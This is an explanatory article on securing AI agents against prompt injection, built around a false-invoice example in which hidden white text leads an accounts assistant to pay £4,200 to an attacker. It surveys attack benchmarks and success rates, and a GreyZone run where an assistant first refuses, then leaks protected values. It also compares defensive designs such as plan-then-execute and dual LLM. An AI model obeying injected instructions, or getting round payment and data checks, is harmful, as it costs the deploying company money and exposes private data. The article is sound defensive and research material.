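# Security boundaries for AI agents: limiting authority, credentials, tools and audit records under attack

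## What an agent's security boundaries are, and why the model cannot enforce them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is complete. Agents write code, handle bank enquiries and assist shoppers. Many read text from strangers, such as incoming mail, web pages, product reviews and support tickets, and the same agents can send messages, move money or change records.

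A security boundary is a limit on that power. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for services that attack agents automatically, defines it as a requirement that any use of a resource or tool stay within both the application's permissions and the authority of whoever made the request. Engineers faced this problem long before language models, wherever a program with broad permissions took input from people with narrow ones. Agents make it harder because the model decides what to do next based on text that an attacker may have written. Software outside the model therefore has to enforce the boundary, and the way an agent works makes this possible.

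### The agent loop

Take an assistant in the accounts department of a small company. It reads the invoices that suppliers send by email, and it has tools to look up a supplier in the ledger, to pay a supplier and to send mail. A clerk types a request to pay the invoices that came in today. What happens next follows a fixed pattern, which Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes roughly as follows:

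1. The application sends the model the clerk's request together with a list of tools, giving the name of each and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, for instance a ledger lookup with a supplier's name.
3. The application takes the name and the arguments out of the reply and runs its own code, such as a database query or a payment request.
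4. The application adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model either requests another call, which repeats the cycle from step 2, or writes a final answer, which ends it.

"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. Between steps 2 and 3, the application holds a request that has not yet had any effect, and trusted code can still refuse it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes from this that software should treat the model's output as one input when deciding whether to allow an action, and never as the decision itself.

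Whoever runs the tool controls that point. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and some code execution on its own servers, and a single request from the application may trigger several searches before the application gets a reply. Anthropic would have to add any check between request and execution for these tools. The company that deploys the agent learns of the calls afterwards.

### Prompt injection

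Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool, and never needs access to the agent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes both from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. An injected instruction need not break any such policy. "Pay this account" is an ordinary request to an accounts assistant, and is a problem only because it comes from an attacker.

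A conventional program can often keep commands and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a web form, and a poorly written application pastes it into a query and executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret any value as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it takes in a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one from everything before it. When a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text asking for approval, the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text are both just earlier tokens in that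 sequence.

Developers label parts of the sequence as coming from the system's operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to give each role a different weight. The labels can be similar. In the message format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies, a tool's result goes inside a message with the role of user. The clerk's request and the supplier's invoice therefore arrive in the same kind of message, and a type field inside it distinguishes them.

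*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that several models inferred a passage's role from its style, and that role labels made almost no difference. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 percent with correct labels, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent with the entire conversation labelled as user text. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern for other roles and other models, so a line in an invoice can pass for a request from the user by sounding like one.

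The two accounts differ on how fundamental the problem is. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because the technology has no inherent distinction between instruction and data. Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to how present models represent roles, which leaves open the possibility that better training could fix it. Training does lower the rate at which attacks succeed, by amounts that vary greatly with the attacker's effort. But that rate only describes attacks someone has tried, and a company that lets an agent make payments needs to know what happens when an attack succeeds.

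### The confused deputy

The standard term for what the attacker exploits, a "confused deputy", comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a three-page account of an accident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics on which language features people used in a file named STAT in the same directory. To let it write to STAT, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write files anywhere in SYSX.

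Users of the compiler could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output. One user supplied the name of BILL, the file in SYSX that held Tymshare's billing information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy then looks for the faulty line of code and finds none. The compiler should not refuse output files in other directories, because users have good reasons to name them. It should not refuse SYSX either, since some users have legitimate access there, and a rule that protects BILL by name would need revising whenever someone added another sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence. From then on, the compiler had authority from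 both the user who started it and the licence, and it had no way to tell the operating system which one to use for a given file.

Each part of the story has a counterpart in the accounts assistant.

| Hardy's compiler | The accounts assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler, acting for both its user and Tymshare | The agent: the model and the software that runs its calls |
| The user who names the output file | The sender of the invoice |
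| The name BILL, given as a destination for output | An account number, given as a destination for payment |
| The home files licence | The company's payment credential |
| The operating system, which checks the licence and allows the write | The payment service, which checks the credential and pays |
| The lost billing records | The lost money |

The confused deputy comparison fits agents imperfectly. Tymshare's first repair was a new system call that let the compiler state whose authority it was using. That could work for two authorities because a programmer knew, at each point where the compiler opened a file, whose purpose the file served. An agent's code has no such points, because the model computes the agent's purpose at any moment from the clerk's words and the invoice's together. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, similarly places the older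 ambiguity in which principal (the person or organisation behind a request) the deputy serves, and the agent's ambiguity in what its principal intended. David C concludes that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" and they can only limit the damage its confusion causes. Hardy's lasting remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it.

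*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, to mean an agent that answers a legitimate user's request with permissions the user lacks. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which can read the personnel database, provides them. The invoice attack fits only the wider sense, in which the less privileged party can be anyone whose text reaches the agent.

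*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states two design principles that explain what went wrong at Tymshare and recur in nearly every defence for agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with only the permissions the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The compiler needed to write one file in SYSX but had permission to write them all. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, and Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a foolproof way of identifying where each request comes from. Tymshare's operating system did check the write to BILL, but it checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, not on whose behalf the compiler was writing. An agent's software can make the same mistake whenever it checks a payment.

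### Four limits

For an agent, the question of what an attacker can do divides into four.

Authority defines which effects the agent may cause, on which objects and on whose behalf. An attacker wants the agent to use its legitimate authority for a purpose nobody approved. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The limit has failed when an action passes every identity check but nobody requested it, such as a valid payment to a payee with no explanation from the clerk or in the ledger.

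A credential is the key, password or token that a service accepts as proof of authority. An attacker who obtains it can use the service without going through the agent, and so bypasses every check placed around the agent. The risk is greatest with a static API key, a fixed secret that a program presents to a service. Surapani and colleagues point out that anyone who has the key can use it, and the service cannot tell the intended agent from a thief. One sign of theft is a request that carries the agent's token but comes from a machine where the agent does not run. The agent loop offers some protection because, according to Anthropic, the model receives only a tool's description and results, never the code behind it. The application can therefore keep the payment key in code that the model does not see.

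An attacker who targets an agent's tools wants it to use a function the task doesn't need, or to use a permitted function with a wider scope. If an agent told to "pay today's invoices" succeeds in deleting a mailbox, the limit on tools has failed. But a short list of tools is not enough to limit an agent's authority. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether a call with particular values may go ahead. Any agent that pays invoices needs a payment tool, and an attacker's account number has the same valid format as a supplier's.

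The audit record is the stored account of what the agent did and with whose permission. An attacker wants to leave no trace, or one that leads away from them. The record has failed if an investigator cannot trace an action to a human sponsor, a policy and a decision. Surapani and colleagues count this failure as a threat in its own right. The agent's own description of events cannot replace the record. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark does not accept an agent's statement that it disclosed private information as proof of a leak; the evidence has to show that the information reached someone who should not have it. An agent's claim that nothing happened should also be checked against evidence.

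### The threat model

The attacker controls content that the agent reads, including email bodies, attachments, web pages, support tickets, product descriptions and anything a tool returns. The attacker does not control the application's code, its keys or the policy that defines what the agent may do. The assumption about the model is the worst case: once it has read hostile text, it may request any tool call, with any arguments, that the attacker wants. Mellafe Zuvic likewise places the software and tools inside the trusted zone and the model outside it, as an untrusted interpreter of text.

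Assuming that an attacker controls the agent's tool calls is useful even though most injected instructions may well fail against a given model. David C advises designers to estimate the damage from an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A limit that keeps this damage acceptable does so however often injections succeed. The assumption also covers backdoors. Someone who tampered with a model before its release could train it to respond to a trigger phrase with a harmful action, and finding such a backdoor in a model's weights remains an open research problem. The harmful action would still be a tool call, and Mellafe Zuvic notes that a check on tool calls treats it just like one caused by an injected email.

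The policy must come from somewhere the model cannot influence, a condition that is easy to break in practice. If the model proposes its own permissions, or software builds the list of approved accounts from the model's reading of past invoices, text that corrupts a request can also corrupt the rule that should have blocked it. Mellafe Zuvic also rules out policy that an operator prepares in advance with a model's help, a strict requirement that will exclude some convenient ways of setting up an agent.

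The threat model leaves out some attackers that a real company would have to consider. Surapani and colleagues, by contrast, include insiders who grant overly broad credentials, network attackers who replay old requests and tool providers who misdescribe their tools. The threat model also does not cover a model that misleads its user in plain text, because checks on tool calls do not examine its replies.

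### A false invoice, with no protection in place

One of today's emails carries an invoice for £4,200 that appears to come from a regular supplier. Below the total, a paragraph in white text on a white background says the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, asks for payment there and says there is no need to raise the change with anyone.

The clerk asks the assistant to pay the day's invoices. The model requests the mail, and the application fetches it and adds the text to the conversation. The clerk cannot see the white letters, but a program that extracts text from a document ignores colour, so the hidden paragraph is added too. The model then requests a ledger lookup, which returns the supplier's old account number. That number contradicts the invoice, but the hidden paragraph already includes an explanation for the difference.

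Next the model requests a payment of £4,200 to the new account. The application confirms that a payment tool exists and that the amount and account number have the right format, then runs the tool with the company's credential. The payment service receives a valid credential and a well-formed order, so it makes the payment. The application reports success to the model, which accurately tells the clerk that it has paid all of today's invoices.

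Only the limit on authority failed in this sequence, because nothing compared the account in the request with the accounts the company had agreed to pay. Nobody stole a key, and the agent used no tool outside its task. The audit record shows a clerk's request followed by a payment, but it has no entry that would let an investigator connect the account number to the email it came from.

The same paragraph could just as easily have contained an instruction to send out a copy of the ledger. The assistant can read the ledger and send mail to any address, so the attack would have needed only two tool calls, and no missing money would have alerted anyone. In Mellafe Zuvic's test case, which is close to this one, an injected text changes the account in a merchant's payout from the verified one to the attacker's. The verified account is stored in a policy that the text cannot alter.

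### Who is responsible for the limits

Several parties helped build the assistant, and they control different parts of it. In June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published a brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, that divides the work among them.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief expects model developers to anticipate how others will deploy their models, support downstream safeguards and keep working on defences against prompt injection. Deployers, who offer the agent to users, have the most responsibilities: isolating the agent's environment, applying least privilege, watching for anomalous behaviour, validating inputs and outputs, and keeping audit logs where appropriate. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much to let it do, and the brief notes that the potential damage grows with the permissions they grant. It also gives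 a role to third parties such as merchants and host sites, which may be able to detect the scope of an agent's authority.

The division follows a technical judgement about where firm limits are possible. Models and the harness around them (the software that manages prompts, memory and tool use) fail in ways that are hard to predict. Access to files, networks and tools suits conventional controls that give the same result every time, and the Forum recommends placing these controls outside the agent's reasoning, where no text can override them. It also cites a rule of thumb, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", that the danger rises sharply when one agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The accounts assistant meets all three conditions through its ledger, inbox and outgoing mail.

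The Forum defines tooling and harness providers as those who supply tools or harnesses for others to integrate, but assigns them no specific duties in its division of roles. Yet in the same brief it calls the harness a natural control point for verification and enforcement, because the agent's actions pass through it, as the £4,200 payment did. If the harness does not compare the account number with an approved list, that check falls to the deployer. Here the deployer is the clerk's employer, which chose the assistant's tools and gave it the payment credential.

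## How often injected instructions succeed

The false invoice worked because the model followed the instructions in the hidden paragraph. Whether a real model would follow them depends on the model, how the attacker words the paragraph and how many invoices the attacker can send. Published success rates from 2025 and 2026 range from zero to 100 percent. Much of that variation comes from what testers count as a success and how hard their attackers try.

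### How the tests work

A typical test gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated environment and places an injected instruction in something the agent will read while doing it. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, as defined by the test.

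Many later studies use the AgentDojo benchmark, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. The version in use in 2026 has 97 legitimate tasks in settings such as office email, banking and travel booking, which are combined with attackers' goals to make 949 attacked instances. Its simulated tools keep state, so a payment changes a balance that the checking software can inspect. InjecAgent, which Zhan and colleagues published the same year, has 1,054 attacked instances and a simpler design. It gives the agent a tool result that already contains the injected instruction, then checks whether the agent requests the tool the attacker wants.

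An agent's request for a harmful action becomes a breach only if the application runs the request and the effect occurs. Suppose the accounts assistant requests the £4,200 payment but the payment service rejects the account number. A test that counts attempts would record the attack as a success, while a test that counts outcomes would record it as a failure. A low success rate can also mislead because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, an attack that times out or never reaches the agent doesn't show whether the agent would have resisted it.

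### Attempts by 27 models

Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models that counted how often they requested an unauthorised action, while software blocked any real effect. The 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for high-volume work, requested the action in 60.3 percent of trials on average. The 15 flagship models averaged 18.9 percent.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini made the unauthorised request every time and Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did, but both groups contain models with high rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups, and sorted the models by price and suitability rather than by known company use. The data come from Mellafe Zuvic's own companion study, so independent replication would be useful.

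In separate tests, Mellafe Zuvic compared two wordings of the same dangerous request. One was crude, and the other presented the action as a step the agent had to take to finish the user's task. Google's gemma-3-12b-it never acted on the crude wording but attempted the action in 57 percent of trials with the other. For mistral-large, the rate rose from 3 to 46 percent. Testing only the crude wording would have made both models look safe. The comparisons used texts by one author, one delivery route and single-turn conversations.

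In a smaller experiment with a replica of a payment assistant, Mellafe Zuvic disguised the injected message as a routine update about finance details. Two inexpensive models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, each requested the attacker's payout in all ten trials.

### Other definitions of success

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, used a definition even further from a breach. The attacker wins if a particular string appears in the model's reply, and no tool ever runs. They built three games:

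- In the instruction game, a document that the user wants summarised also contains an order to output a marker.
- In the retrieval game, the model's input includes another customer's record with a secret string in it.
- In the tool game, a tool's output asks for an action that the policy forbids.

Each game has eight tasks, and a harmless version of each task checks whether the model would have produced the string anyway. Testing both versions of every task on two models, with no defence and under five defence conditions, took 576 runs. Without a defence, the attacker won 37.5 percent of the time overall, but the rate varied widely between games. The attacker won 0 of 16 runs in the instruction game, 3 of 16 in the retrieval game and 15 of 16 in the tool game.

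Putting markers around the untrusted text and telling the model to treat it as data did not lower the overall success rate, which was 43.8 percent (21 of 48 runs) with the markers, compared with 18 of 48 without them. The increase is too small to show that the markers did harm. The two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, are also much smaller than those used in commercial agents, so these percentages are weak evidence about larger systems.

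GreyZone sets a much stricter standard. Zhou and colleagues assembled ten open-source applications, including an email assistant, a banking assistant and an online shop, and wrote 46 attack scenarios for them. Each scenario specifies what the attacker can access, and a separate program checks the application's records for proof of a violation. They have reported only two runs, both using Promptfoo, an automated attack service that bases each new message on the agent's last reply.

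In the first run, the attacker posed as a colleague of the developers and asked a coding agent to reveal an access key. The agent refused through all ten messages and never included the key in a reply. But it agreed to a harmless connection test, and the attacker used the resulting error code as a pretext for the next request.

In the second run, an ordinary member of a group chat asked an assistant for figures from a management-only memo held by a second, private agent. The assistant refused at first. In the fourth message, the attacker claimed that the project lead had given approval, and the assistant accepted this without checking. In the fifth, the attacker told it to contact the private agent directly. The assistant did so, received all three protected values and posted them in the group. One leak in two runs is too little data to estimate a success rate, but the second run shows that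 an agent may comply with a request it first refused.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows only how well it resists those attacks. Developers can raise the score by training the defence on the same attacks or similar ones, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and write something new. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters, using twelve published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. Most of them had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

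The researchers attacked each defence with a method suited to it. In the automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to produce better candidates. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. The success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the twelve defences.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, standard attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent against two defences that reword or mark up the prompt, but an adaptive search raised the rate above 95 percent for both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Nasr and colleagues also tested four separate detector programs, which try to recognise injected text, and even the most resistant let through 71 percent of attacks.

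These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and in the detector tests the search program could see how confident the detector was. Someone who emails a false invoice to a company may never learn what the agent did with it. But the human participants succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated, often with little information or feedback. On a selected subset of scenarios, the humans collectively broke all of them, while the automated search broke 69 percent. An automated test may therefore find no weakness even when one exists.

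### What developers report

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, as quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 percent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two figures also come from Anthropic, which competes with both companies.

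According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes for AI testing. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios across coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models scored almost perfectly. The outside partners make the test more credible than an internal one. But the attacks are a fixed set, and given the results of Nasr and colleagues, it would be unwise to treat 2.0 percent as the success rate for someone who writes new attacks specifically against Opus 5.

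Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation the company reports. Anthropic also cautions that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

Results also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat contrasts two findings from Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's safeguards on.

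Safeguards outside the model made a larger difference in browsing. Attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without them and 0.5 percent with them, according to a later VentureBeat article. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not have those safeguards, so the lower figure may not apply to it. The article also shows that developers are hard to compare, because OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services, and gives a robustness score instead of an attack success rate.

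Gray Swan also publishes its own comparison of newer models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the tracker's attack success rates as 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Claude models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3 percent across 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, although it has worked with Anthropic on one benchmark and with Nvidia on others. The choice of model matters because current models in late 2026 ranged from almost always resisting these attacks to almost always failing to.

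### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Anthropic tested its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5 by giving its own adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, and wrote that a 1 percent success rate "still represents meaningful risk."

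Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how far off the formula's predictions can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5 after one, ten and 100 attempts. The table compares these and the figures above with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
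|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the predictions, most likely because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent resists every attack in half of its scenarios and fails against 2 percent of attacks in the other half. Its average failure rate is 1 percent, but the probability that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario succeeds is about 43 percent, rather than the 63 percent expected if every scenario had a 1 percent failure rate. The average understates the risk for a company whose agent works in the weaker half, where the probability is about 87 percent.

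Treating attempts as independent also ignores what the attacker learns between them. In GreyZone's group chat, Promptfoo learned from the first three refusals what the assistant would accept, and its fifth message succeeded. An attacker who finds a text that works can also reuse it against every company with a similar agent. Later attempts then have a far better chance than the first, so the single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to the total damage.

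### Whether better models can end the problem

On the newer benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5 in about two months. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios, a result The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is strong evidence that the success rate isn't high, but weaker evidence that it is zero. If attacks succeeded in 2.3 percent of such scenarios, a test of 129 independent ones would still show no successes about one time in twenty. The calculation also assumes that real attackers resemble the ones in the test, and that assumption failed for the twelve defences.

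The same Decoder article reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic wrote of its Opus 4.5 results that no browser agent is immune. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre shares that doubt, and lower success rates don't refute his argument, which is about how language models process text. The newer results suggest that a well-defended model can make attacks take more effort. That may be enough for an assistant that summarises public web pages, but not for one that can transfer money out of a bank account.

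### Attacks outside the laboratory

People have planted instructions for AI models in real documents. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden prompts in 17 research preprints, some in white text, telling AI reviewers to assess the papers favourably. A hidden prompt proves that somebody attempted an injection, but not that a reviewer used a model or that the prompt changed the model's verdict.

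In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The release installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of developers who updated. Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described how an attacker could put instructions in the title of a bug report to take over the AI system that sorted Cline's reports, and from there reach the credentials the project used to publish its software.

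## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

In the attack that Khan described, the AI system that read strangers' bug reports also had a route to Cline's publishing credentials. Network services once had the same weakness, and their developers responded with privilege separation, which splits a program so that the part exposed to hostile input has few rights and a small trusted part has the rest.

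### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is software for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server must accept data from anyone who connects, before it knows who they are. It also needs superuser rights, meaning full control of the machine, to check passwords, open terminals and prove the server's identity with a secret key. When one process did all of this, a programming error in the code that handled network data could let an attacker take full control of the machine.

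Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided the server into two processes. A child process handles all network traffic. Until someone logs in, it runs under an otherwise unused identity and sees an empty directory in place of the file system. Its parent, the monitor, keeps the superuser rights and accepts a short list of requests from the child. The list changes as the login proceeds:

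1. At first the child may ask only for encryption parameters and for a signature that proves the server's identity.
2. Once the two sides have agreed on encryption keys, the child may ask only whether a user name is valid.
3. After that, it may submit a password or other proof of identity, and the monitor decides whether the login succeeds.

The monitor shuts down if it receives any invalid request. It also signs what the child submits and returns only the signature, never the secret key, so an attacker who controls the child can't steal the key.

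After the split, about two thirds of the code, counting libraries, ran without special rights. The new monitor and its supporting code came to about 3,000 lines, and logins were not noticeably slower. Provos and colleagues examined five known flaws in OpenSSH and a library it uses. Three could have given control of the machine to an attacker who had not logged in. With separation, that attacker would have controlled only the child process, which had almost no rights. The other two let a logged-in user become superuser, but would have given that user no additional rights under separation. OpenSSH later made privilege separation the default.

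The child process can still open network connections from the machine, use up its resources and send the monitor malformed requests in search of another bug. Provos and colleagues therefore stress that developers should carefully audit the interface between the two processes.

### What carries over to agents

Agent designers can adopt OpenSSH's central assumption that the attacker gains complete control of the part that reads. They can also keep the interface between that part and the trusted part narrow, and have the trusted part perform any operation that needs a secret instead of handing the secret over.

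The monitor's decisions are harder to reproduce for an AI agent. OpenSSH can check a password against a stored record, and the login protocol fixes which request should come next. An agent's monitor would have to determine whether the clerk intends to send £4,200 to a particular account, and the sequence of requests changes with each task.

OpenSSH also gives the child all of the user's rights after login. This is acceptable because the data the child reads comes from that same user. But the accounts assistant uses the clerk's rights while it reads text from strangers, so the clerk's ordinary rights are what an attacker wants.

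OpenSSH's monitor is conventional code that checks each message against a fixed format. If the trusted half of an agent is a language model, free text from the exposed half can carry a prompt injection into it. Splitting an agent into two models therefore adds little security unless something restricts what passes between them.

### Six designs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to impose such restrictions. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so each design prevents the agent from doing some tasks. They assess these losses by reasoning through ten case studies but do not measure them.

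In the **action-selector** pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might offer a link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. Text in the results cannot affect the model, but whoever writes the request can still influence which action it chooses, so every action on the list must be safe to trigger. The agent can't summarise a document or sort files by their content, and it rejects legitimate requests that its developers did not foresee.

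In the **plan-then-execute** pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request before it reads anything else, and software allows the agent to make only those calls. For "send today's schedule to my boss", the list contains a calendar read and an email to the boss. An instruction planted in the calendar cannot add a third call, but it can change the body of the email. Ordinary calls may also be enough for an attack, since an agent limited to finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public network drive. The pattern also rules out tasks whose next step depends on the last result, such as reading the answer to a database query and then deciding whether to run another.

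In the **map-reduce** pattern, a separate model without tools reads each document and may return only a constrained answer, such as a number or a yes or no. Conventional code or another model then combines the answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to an accounts department. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the email, but could have done the same with a real invoice, and the malicious file cannot affect the other files. Constraining the answers also discards information. A tool that compares products this way has to reduce each review to categories such as "easy to use", and it loses any point that fits none of them.

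*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a design with two models and a controller, of which map-reduce is a special case. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumes that it could start acting against the user at any moment. The controller, which is conventional software, stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the names. It may pass on the content of an answer only if it can verify that the content is harmless, for instance because it is one of a fixed set of categories.

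Untrusted text can still control the content of the stored answers, which a person may read. Willison describes a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into a website in return for a picture of a monkey. The privileged model also cannot reason about text it never receives. In the case study of a coding agent, the quarantined model converts documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most, so the coding model gets no explanations or examples. Willison called his solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

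In the **code-then-execute** pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program before anything reads untrusted data, and the program calls tools and quarantined models as it runs. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system works this way. Conditions and loops make a program more flexible than a list of calls. Untrusted text can still alter the values the program handles and, if the program branches on one of those values, which branch it takes. But the program cannot take a step it doesn't already contain. When an invoice refers to terms in a separate contract, the program will open the contract only if the model anticipated the need.

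**Context-minimization** deals with injections in the user's own prompt. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add an instruction to give a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply. The customer's text still shapes the query, so in a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, an injection could make the search skip the warnings in a leaflet. The model also can't respond to anything the query left out. The accounts assistant gains little from this design, because the hostile text comes from the supplier's email and the clerk is trusted.

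Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining the designs, since no single one is likely to suffice for every use.

### The false invoice under two of the designs

Suppose the accounts assistant uses plan-then-execute. Before it opens any mail, the model turns the clerk's request into a plan to fetch today's invoices, look up each supplier in the ledger and pay each invoice. The hidden paragraph can no longer make the assistant email the ledger to a stranger, because the plan contains no call that sends mail.

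However, the plan has to leave the account number and the amount blank, because nobody has read the invoice yet. The model fills them in afterwards, using the attacker's account number from the hidden paragraph. The assistant makes the calls the clerk's request required, in the right order, but pays £4,200 to the attacker.

The dual LLM design produces the same result by a longer route:

1. The privileged model requests today's mail, and the controller stores it as `$invoice`.
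2. The privileged model asks for the amount and account number in `$invoice`. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, including the hidden paragraph.
3. The quarantined model follows the hidden paragraph and returns the attacker's account number, which the controller stores as `$account`.
4. The privileged model requests a payment of `$amount` to `$account`. The controller inserts the stored values and makes the payment.

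The privileged model never read the attacker's text, so the attacker could not have injected instructions into it. A format check on `$account` would not catch the substitution.

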